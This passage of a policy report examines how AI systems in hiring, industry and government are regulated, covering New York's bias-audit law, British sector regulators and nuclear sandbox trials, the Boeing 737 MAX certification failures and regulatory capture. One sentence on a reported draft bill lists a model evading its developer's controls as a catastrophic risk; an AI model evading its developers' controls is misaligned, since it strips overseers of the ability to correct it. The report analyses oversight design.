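Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints. After the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But few complaints would be expected whether or not employers were obeying the law, because most callers could not get through and an applicant who never received a notice would not know there was a tool to complain about.

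The department had not asked for this job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga said that it lacked expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. The department could consult the technology office on AI, but someone had to request the help. Whether an existing agency or a new one should do such work is a wider question.

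Sources also disagree about the department's powers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. Even if *Null Compliance* is right, the department could still do a good deal, since it needs no special power to read audits that companies post on their own websites.

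### What New York has changed since

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and closer reviews of bias audits with help from the technology office. It also said it would monitor whether companies repeat their audits each year, and would use interviews and tool demonstrations so that its staff no longer rely on documents alone.

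However, it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt add that it declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some. Counting the accepted recommendations understates how much these refusals matter. A better complaints process will help applicants who know that a tool rejected them, but the employers hardest to catch tell applicants nothing.

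A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026. He had worked on AI-driven discrimination, among other things, at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. The department has become much more aggressive under him. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes lawsuits and settlements over delivery workers' pay, and new rules on hotel fees. Its April account of the department's priorities does not include Local Law 144.

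The New York City Council has not strengthened the audit duty so far. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) instead orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) picked out three recent developments in employment AI for lawyers to know about, and its New York example was still the Comptroller's audit. This suggests that the department had not begun to fine employers under the audit law, since fines would have been a more obvious example.

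The city's response to a related audit is a reason for caution. The Comptroller's office also audited how city agencies govern their own use of AI, and made recommendations in 2023. A follow-up in September 2026 found that the city had only partly carried them out. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

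### How many countries require an outside check?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), by a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, compared how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It found that more than 40% of them had "relatively stable" arrangements for independent verification and continued review. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI.

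The figure for verification overstates how much checking countries require, because a country can qualify without making any company submit to a check. According to the report's appendix, a country qualifies if it has a certification scheme that its government runs or recognises, even a voluntary one, and has published a finding on at least one system or organisation since 2024. A country can also qualify through laws alone, without evidence that anyone has carried them out. The comparison counts EU rules for France, Germany and Italy, so these three may have been credited for duties that do not begin until December 2027.

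New York's arrangements might do fairly well by this standard, since the law requires an outside audit every year. The comparison measures whether arrangements exist, as the first check did, but at the national level. It could not test what the Comptroller tested by phone.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined whether rules are compulsory. It covers AI models with many uses, so it overlaps only partly with laws on high-risk deployments. It found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Self-assessment was the most common form. Many governments therefore say that AI should be tested, but few legally require it, and even fewer assign the testing to an outside party.

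South Korea has one of the six binding provisions. Article 30 of its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, deals with verifying and certifying AI. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of high-risk, need only make an effort to have it certified beforehand, so a company that tries and fails can still offer it.

Brazil has gone further in one field, the judiciary. A 2025 resolution of its National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires audits of the impact assessments for AI that the courts use. This comes close to the second check, because somebody has to examine the assessment itself. The resolution doesn't cover other fields, so a Brazilian judge's research software may be examined more closely than the software in a Brazilian refinery.

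Poorer countries that want to write similar rules face an extra difficulty. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) notes that people in advanced economies have developed most of the methods for auditing and certifying AI, mainly for their own use. A regulator in Ethiopia, one of the 24 countries in the comparison, could quickly copy the EU's list of high-risk uses but would have much more trouble finding an auditor who could tell whether dispatch software understands callers in Amharic.

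## Should the regulator be a new body or an existing one?

New York City assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a consumer protection department that lacked expertise in AI and discrimination. A government that wants to avoid this mistake has three main options. It can create a single AI regulator, have each existing regulator cover AI in its own field, or keep the existing regulators and set up a central body of technical experts to help them.

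### A single AI regulator

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale in the United States. He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would not be enough to deal with the harm that complex algorithms can do. His agency would classify algorithms and set standards for them. Most would face light rules, such as a duty to disclose information, but the most dangerous would need the agency's approval before anyone could sell them.

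Tutt's case rests largely on expertise and uniform rules. One agency could build a staff who understood how algorithms fail, so that a dozen agencies wouldn't each have to learn the subject separately. With approval before sale, an outsider would also make the second of the four checks, on whether the assessment is sound, before anyone got hurt. The EU's AI Act requires this outside check before sale for only a few uses.

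The main objection to a new regulator is that the danger depends on where people use the AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which set Britain's policy, notes that a chatbot poses very different risks when it gives medical advice than when it summarises a long article. The department thought existing regulators were best placed to judge such differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites several critics who make a related objection to nuclear-style controls on AI, that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of technology while AI has uses throughout the economy.

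The hypothetical chemical plant shows why this objection is serious. Its AI system is dangerous mainly because it shares a sensor with the automatic trip. An AI agency could test the software thoroughly and approve it without inspecting the wiring, and so miss the shared sensor.

Hatz replies to the critics that a precedent can be useful even when the technologies differ, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI. A stronger defence is that the agency could examine the software once for all its customers and leave each site to the regulator that already inspects it. But each site's regulator would also have to understand AI, so the country would still need expertise in more than one place.

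### Britain's choice of existing regulators

The British government decided in March 2023 not to create an AI regulator. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force, because the government thought rigid new duties could hold back innovation.

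The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged the main weakness of this approach, which is that AI can cut across regulators' remits. Companies had complained that the resulting rules were uncertain and inconsistent. In response, the department planned to monitor risks across the economy from within government, look for gaps and support trials. It also expected to legally require regulators to consider the principles, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary approach was working.

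The government that made this decision left office in 2024, but existing regulators were still overseeing AI in 2026. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, still bases its approach to AI on a 1974 law, and its account of that approach mentions no new duty to consider the principles. Central government's more recent action has concerned the most capable systems. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures against "increasingly powerful AI". The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre joined the announcement, but no workplace or nuclear regulator did.

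### AI as one more workplace risk

HSE wants employers eventually to manage AI "in the same way as any other risk". The 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies to AI as much as to a forklift truck. An employer must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including the risk of cyberattacks, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also polices the safety of machinery and other products for use at work, which gives it some power over suppliers.

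Cedrec's *HSE's Regulatory Approach to AI* (2025) reports that HSE has found four main uses of AI in firms: inspecting equipment and predicting failures; helping to manage safety; controlling vehicles, robots and process plant; and monitoring workers. Safety management includes help with risk assessments, so inspectors may already be reading assessments that AI helped to write.

HSE doesn't describe a separate kind of inspection for AI. Its inspectors apply the ordinary duties, so they can ask for the risk assessment and check whether the controls exist. This should work well for some of the dangers HSE lists. For example, if staff ignore alerts because they get too many, an inspector will probably be able to see this in the alarm log. An inspector would find it much harder to discover that a model's training data left out a situation that will one day arise at the plant.

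Under the goal-setting law, whether a firm has done everything "reasonably practicable" depends partly on what good firms do, but HSE acknowledges that benchmarks for AI are still developing. Until they exist, two inspectors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same system. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, and to consult on changes to the rules for reporting accidents. The consultation would be a good opportunity to require employers to report whether AI was involved in an accident, which would help HSE decide where to inspect.

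### What the nuclear regulators ask of an operator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. A licensee has to argue in a safety case that it has reduced its risks, including any from AI, to as low as is reasonably practicable. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles for AI that ONR developed with its Canadian and American counterparts, the CNSC and the NRC. The paper is not binding, and approval by one of the three regulators does not commit the others.

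The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure could affect safety and how much the AI does without people.

| | People can check the output before acting on it | Little or no time for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no direct effect on safety** | The operator may have more freedom to use AI | The operator must keep the system from degrading |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | The operator needs a robust way to verify each output, for example when AI helps design a safety system | The AI must work, or something more robust must contain its failure, for example when AI controls a reactor |

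The chemical plant's AI system belongs at the bottom right. An operator approves its advice, which would normally place it at the bottom left, but the operator relies on the same faulty sensor as the system, so the approval is a weak check.

Suppose a nuclear company wants AI to advise staff in a reactor control room. No standard covers this, so the three regulators would expect the company to start with existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify their gaps and manage the remaining risk. The company should consider whether a simpler technology would do, and define what the AI does, what staff do and how staff can take back control. Once the system is in use, the company has to watch for changes in the data and the model's performance.

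The regulators' most important point is that nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They also think testing alone cannot give much assurance about most AI systems. The invented chemical plant's assessment assumed that the AI would give dangerous advice once in 100 years. If the regulators are right, no engineer could currently justify that figure.

The regulators respond by relying on simpler, independent equipment to limit the damage. Suppose the plant's engineers assumed they would receive dangerous advice once a year and gave the trip its own sensor. To meet the target of one accident in 1,000 years, the trip could fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. The existing trip fails 1 time in 50, so the plant would need one 20 times as reliable. That could be expensive, but engineers know how to measure a trip's reliability.

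One of the regulators' examples also supports leaving AI oversight to people who know the industry. A power station uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. The software doesn't control the reactor directly, but if less maintenance makes the turbines stop unexpectedly, the reactor has to shut down more often, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. A nuclear inspector would be more likely to notice this risk than an AI specialist.

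### ONR's trials

ONR has run two trials in which regulators and companies examined possible uses of AI together. The first covered a robotically operated glovebox (a sealed container for handling hazardous material) and AI that helps engineers judge whether a structure is sound, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) includes the lesson that an operator moving an AI system to a new task should assume its existing training data is no longer adequate.

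The second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste by how radioactive it is. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), participants drafted parts of mock safety cases, in which they had to argue that the requirements were clear, that the system met them at the start and that it would continue to meet them.

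The trial found no fundamental reason why such uses would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation, but it did find practical problems. Good manufacturers produce few defective welds, so developers have few examples to train a model on. The shortage would also make testing difficult, because a model would have to find about 300 defects in a row before testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

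The trial also found that the nuclear sector has few people who can judge an AI product from an outside supplier, and that suppliers may resist disclosing evidence they regard as their intellectual property. The site's operator remains legally accountable even if contractors do much of the work, so it could be responsible for a model it cannot fully examine.

ONR concluded that the trial confirmed that Britain's goal-setting rules are suitable for AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two mock cases. Both involved models that do a single task and stop learning before use, which are among the easiest to assess. One aim of the project was to speed up the use of AI, and ONR says that its report is not a formal regulatory position. A separate team will assess any real application. Research commissioned by ONR and published in April 2026 reached the more cautious conclusion that there is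 not yet a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, though many uses are possible if other technology limits the damage.

### What sector rules assume about software

A regulator can know its industry well and still have rules that suit AI badly. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, reports that the rules in most of the sectors it considered require a manufacturer or operator to track software versions, and to test and recertify a safety system after a change. This works if changes are distinct events and unchanged software keeps behaving as it did when it passed.

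A rule that requires recertification only when software changes is poorly suited to learned systems. Developers may update a model so often that full recertification each time would be impractical. A model can also become unreliable when nobody has changed it. Suppose a plant switches to a new raw material and its reactor runs hotter than anything in the training data. The software is identical to the certified version, so the rule would not trigger a new test.

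The committee therefore wants the rules on updates to cover changes in the system's surroundings as well as its software. ONR reached a similar view in its second trial and added that not every change needs a complete retest. Somebody has to decide which changes do, and whoever made the change usually has the strongest motive to avoid a retest.

Doctors now commonly use AI to help interpret medical images, and they remain responsible for the patient. The committee notes that relying on the doctor in this way is inconsistent with practice in many safety-critical sectors, where a manufacturer has to show before use that the system is safe without a person to catch its mistakes.

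The National Academies committee found that government guidance on AI has improved but is not enough on its own for safety-critical systems. It wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It also suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on people. This is close to what Tutt wanted from his agency, but existing regulators could do much of it. American regulators already differ in when they get involved, with the aviation regulator usually starting early in development and the road safety regulator near the end.

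### A central technical body

HSE, ONR and a medical regulator all need to know how to test a model and when an update requires a new test. Under the third design, one technical body would work this out for all of them, while each regulator would keep its inspectors and make the final decision. Shneiderman's "SWAT team" of algorithm experts is an early version of this design. In Britain, many who commented on the government's 2022 plans argued for stronger central coordination. The National Academies committee thinks general standards for AI have to fit with those of each sector.

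British rules show why it might help to have somebody reconcile regulators' expectations. The Ministry of Defence expects safety arguments for machine learning to depend heavily on testing, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its counterparts think testing alone cannot provide much assurance for most AI. These positions can be reconciled, and doing so would benefit a company that supplies both submarines and power stations.

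The main objection is that regulators may not ask the technical body for help, as New York's consumer department did not. Making consultation compulsory for certain high-risk uses could address this. A harder problem is that each body might assume the other had done the checking, as happened with the Nimrod. If the technical body reports that a model passed its tests, a busy inspector could conclude that the plant is safe. The technical body's reports would therefore have to state what it had not examined, starting with the site.

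In Britain, the AI Security Institute supported HSE's research on AI in major-hazard plants, and HSE and ONR share what they learn through a network of safety regulators. But most of the money is still held centrally. The fund that paid for ONR's second trial had at most £3.6 million for all participating regulators, about 5% of the institute's annual budget.

### Uses that fall between regulators

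Existing regulators can cover AI only where they have a remit. Suppose someone at home asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain and it wrongly tells them to wait until morning. HSE deals with workplaces, and medical device rules generally apply to software that its maker intends for medical use. Britain's consumer law might cover false information, but as DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes it, the relevant duty protects consumers' economic interests. It is therefore unclear which regulator, if any, should check whether the chatbot's medical advice is safe. (The DRCF is a forum of four British regulators that deal with digital services.)

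An existing regulator could also fill such gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office already regulates the use of personal data in every sector. It has audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools and found considerable room for improvement, according to the DRCF. Those audits were voluntary, so the worst companies could presumably decline. But the office did audit the companies behind the tools, which New York's law does not require anyone to do.

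There is another gap when several sectors use the same system. Suppose a hospital, a chemical plant and a nuclear site all use the same model, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) finds that it fails when a sensor drifts. ONR can act against the nuclear operator and warn the other regulators. It has no authority over the hospital, and it may have none over the developer if the developer doesn't hold a nuclear licence. A central body would protect all three sites if it had the power to collect such findings and require the developer to fix the model. If it couldn't require a fix, it could only pass on the warning, which ONR can already do.

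### Who checks the government's own AI?

On 8 September 2026 the British government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. A team identifies risks under nine headings, including finance and harm to people and the environment. It scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores and records what it will do about the risk. It should repeat the exercise for as long as the system is in use.

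This scoring suits late services and overspent budgets better than disasters. Any likelihood below 5% scores 1, so a 1% chance of a £1 billion accident scores 5 (1 for likelihood × 5 for impact). A 90% chance of losing £5,000 also scores 5, although the expected loss is £4,500 rather than £10 million. A safeguard that cut the chance of a fatal accident from 4% to one in a million would leave the score unchanged. The table of impact levels has figures for lost money, downtime and complaints but none for deaths or injuries. Teams can add weightings, and a team responsible for a dangerous system would need to.

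Some of the suggested treatments are also weak. One is to tell users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk and must verify it themselves. The ISO/IEC guide ranks this kind of measure last.

The toolkit also suggests tests by outside experts or by people independent of the project team. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that the toolkit does not specify how independent these testers must be. A colleague from another team in the same organization might therefore qualify.

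No outside body is responsible for checking that departments follow the toolkit, which describes itself as a "starting point". The Government Digital Service "encourages" departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, but sharing is not required, and its purpose is to decide which risks deserve more research.

Departments' own audit and risk committees come closest to providing a check. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises these committees on how to oversee AI. The office audits public spending independently of the government, so it could examine how a department had used the toolkit, but only occasionally and probably after the system was already in use. If the AI affects safety at work, HSE's ordinary duties also apply. But for software that decides who gets a benefit payment, only the people who wrote the risk scores are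 certain to look at them.

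## What makes a regulator independent and able to act?

A regulator of AI, whether new or existing, can fail if it depends too heavily on the companies it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience and the power to ground any aircraft when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

### Boeing staff who worked for the FAA

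Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets employees of some manufacturers do part of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, such as approving design changes and issuing certificates. The FAA (2026) calls Boeing's team an independent group within the company, but Boeing employs its members.

The arrangement has an advantage, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire them all. America's safety record was also excellent, with only one airline passenger death in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

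### How Boeing rated the hazard

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a faulty reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

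Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strictly a manufacturer must guard against a failure. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains how Boeing arrived at it. Pilots in a simulator handled the tail movement that MCAS would cause, but Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger it. On a real flight, the same failure would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews in the crashes had several problems to diagnose at once.

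This is the same kind of mistake as sharing the sensor at the chemical plant. The pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, and the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that distracted them. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond immediately, so an official who only checked Boeing's work against the guidance would have found nothing wrong.

Boeing had created MCAS for high-speed turns, but in March 2016 it revised the software to improve the aircraft's handling at low speeds as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating.

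The FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that he or she had not heard about the one to MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020), though the FAA's own flight-test staff knew about it. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS.

The FAA also treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not adequately cover how several changes add up or how they affect pilots.

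### Two crashes and several inquiries

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people aboard died. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used those switches.

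In December 2018 the FAA assessed the risk of another crash and let the MAX keep flying, The Columbian reported. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Nonpartisan inquiries were more cautious but found much of what one would expect in a captured regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, that they knew too little about MCAS, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who acted for the FAA, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments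 of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House committee answered that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the rules were flawed. Illinois's audits of AI developers, which mainly judge compliance, could have the same weakness.

### What has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. It allows larger fines for manufacturers that pressure employees who act for the FAA, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. When Boeing modified the MAX, the FAA decided for itself whether the new design complied, HSToday reported. The agency also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates each finished MAX needs before it can fly.

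These changes did not solve everything. After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel required by the Act found that even some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA doubted that colleagues could report problems without retaliation. After a fuselage panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air in January 2024, the inspector general's office found that the FAA did not have enough information to judge the risks in Boeing's factories, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues*.

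In September 2025 the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue certificates again, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. After eight months the FAA had found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates. This was a sensible way to test delegation because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own. But these certificates concern how well Boeing has built each aircraft, and MCAS was a design flaw that even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

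The approval of a smaller model, the MAX-7, is better evidence on design. Approval took almost a decade, and the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments. Yet in June 2026 the inspector general's office still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

### Splitting the regulator from the promoter

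Governments have often responded to capture by separating safety work from the promotion of an industry. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Congress abolished it that year and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its promotional work later went to the Department of Energy. The split gave the regulator a single goal but did not make it infallible. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, four years after the NRC opened.

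The US offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a similar conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department divided this work among three bodies. Inspectors no longer worked for an agency that earned money from drilling, but their new bureau still answered to the same cabinet secretary as the other two.

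When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists five of the agency's weaknesses: it lacked independence from the industry, failed to act on credible warnings, had too few staff, lacked technical skill and was complacent about risk. Moving a regulator to a different ministry directly addresses only the lack of independence. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the old ministry, though many of its first staff came from the old agency. The new body has been willing to refuse operators, and in 2024 it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

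### The American nuclear regulator in 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) remained independent for about 50 years. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how that independence weakened after President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 he ordered the White House to review all significant rules from independent agencies, and if the NRC and the White House disagree about a rule, the president decides. In June 2025 he fired one of the NRC's five commissioners. Energy Department officials joined a board that steers the NRC's reform, and the NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year. Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

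In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of such commissions without giving a reason. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that the dissenting justices expected the ruling to end the NRC's independence. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that officials who use the president's power are accountable to voters only if the president can remove them. This argument is serious because a regulator that nobody can remove may be impossible to correct.

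*'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy that month while arguing that growing demand for power requires faster decisions. The commission appears to have the same formal powers as before. A former chair told Camacho that the real test will come when the NRC has to judge reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved.

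Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the White House influences the NRC's rules, because draft rules become public only after the two have agreed. In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its own requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and in July the NRC proposed doing the same. The public has no good way to find out whether the NRC reached that view on scientific grounds or under pressure.

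### What a regulator needs

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: a goal, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it and an accurate model of how it works. Dobbe applies the list to AI systems and the people who use them, but it also fits regulators. The FAA had the power to act on the MAX, but it could not see MCAS clearly and had a poor model of how pilots would respond. These failures suggest seven requirements for an AI regulator.

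A regulator needs secure funding. In February 2026 the inspector general's office found that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Inspectors need travel money to check in person whether safeguards are in place. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public evaluators of AI from a mix of public money and industry fees. The law should set the fees so that the regulator does not have to bargain with companies, as Gujarat's auditors did, or with a ministry it regulates, as Britain's Military Aviation Authority still does.

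A regulator's leaders also need protection from dismissal for unwelcome decisions. Usually, they serve a fixed term and can be removed only for neglect or misconduct. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the leaders of a new federal AI commission in the United States probably could not have this protection. But the ruling concerns the president's powers, so American states and other countries could still provide it.

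The regulator must employ enough technical staff to question what a company tells it. The FAA had too few specialists working on the 737 MAX, and Japan's old agency lacked staff and skill. A regulator can borrow experts for routine work, but it needs some of its own to recognise unusual cases.

Those staff need direct access to systems and their logs. Boeing told the FAA which changes mattered, and the FAA missed an important one. The day before the Lion Air crash, the flight data recorder recorded the sensor fault and the repeated nose-down movements, but the captain's written report left out how the crew regained control. An AI regulator should likewise be able to read a system's logs and compare versions of a model without waiting for the developer to report a significant change.

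A regulator needs the power to stop a deployment and the willingness to use it. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash but did so only after the second.

A regulator should publish its findings. If the FAA had published its December 2018 risk assessment, pilots and airlines could have challenged it before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Even years later, according to The Columbian, the FAA declined to discuss that assessment with experts who were reviewing its methods at Congress's request.

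Finally, somebody outside the regulator has to review its work. Much of what the public knows about the FAA's mistakes comes from outside inquiries. The NRC has a standing committee of independent experts on reactor safety, but in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows the committee's reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Democrats in Congress had objected in July to a bill that would limit the same reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). Concentrating experts on new designs makes sense, but a lot depends on who decides what is new, and for the MAX that was largely Boeing.

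### Who has to prove that a system is dangerous?

Aircraft makers must convince the FAA that a design is safe before the aircraft can carry passengers. A draft federal bill on frontier AI that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would instead require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

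Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require evaluators to report risks that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

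A middle option is the emergency order, which the FAA used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and which California's proposed ASSURE Act would authorize for AI.

| | Who has to make the case | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before use | The developer, to the regulator | Nobody can use the system |
| Emergency order | The regulator decides, and the developer can appeal | The system stops until the appeal |
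| Court order, as in Anthropic's draft | The government, to a judge | The system stays in use |

The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because, as the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators pointed out, nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Whoever bears the burden will therefore often lose. Licensing could keep useful systems off the market for years, and the court test could leave dangerous ones in use. The word "imminent" makes the court test even harder to meet, since a system can be unacceptably dangerous without being likely to cause a disaster soon.

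Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". The best argument for making the government win in court first is that, if the president can dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will, a licensing power could become a presidential power to decide which models Americans may use. The Supreme Court has just strengthened that argument. Even so, an emergency order that a judge must review within days seems a better answer to the worry. It also suits systems already in use, whose faults may appear long after any licence.

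### The case against a powerful regulator

Review takes time, and delay can cost lives. Suppose a hospital AI system would save 200 lives a year and a review delays it by six months, at a cost of 100 lives. Suppose also that 1 such system in 20 has a flaw that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed, and that the review always finds it. The review then saves 50 lives per system on average, so it does more harm than good. If it took only two months, it would cost about 33 lives and be worth doing. (All these figures are invented.)

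Deadlines can make a regulator more useful, but only if it has enough staff to meet them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has 18 months to review a reactor design, with fewer staff than before. Political control can also cause delay. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026.

The direct cost of licensing is easy to justify at high-hazard sites but harder to justify for small companies with low-risk products. These companies might struggle with paperwork that Boeing or Anthropic could easily afford. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring licences only for uses where a failure could kill people.

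Capture is a more fundamental objection, because a powerful regulator is worth capturing. Separating the regulator from the body that promotes the industry helps, but the regulator still gets much of its information from the industry. It can also come under the control of a government that wants the industry to grow, as the NRC shows. Without a regulator, however, the company checks itself, which is even less independent. Capture is therefore a better argument for outside review than for having no regulator.

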